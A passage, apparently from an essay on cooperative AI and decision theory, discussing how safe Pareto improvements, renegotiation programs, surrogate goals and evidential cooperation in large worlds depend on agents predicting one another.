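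Safe Pareto improvements also rely on prediction. A renegotiation program has to recognise another one, so each side must know something about the other's program. A surrogate goal requires less prediction, because only the agent making the threat has to predict how the other will respond. But it achieves nothing if the threatening agent never learns of it.

Agents can't get this knowledge from similarity of reasoning alone, though those who rely on it may also have less need of these remedies. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that agents in ECL, unlike those in other forms of acausal trade, don't usually need to verify that the other is cooperating, and that racing to commit first seems to make little sense there. An agent that can't detect a clash of demands can't respond to one, so its mistakes about the baseline are more likely to make it miss part of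 the gains, as Alice and Bob did, than to set off a conflict.
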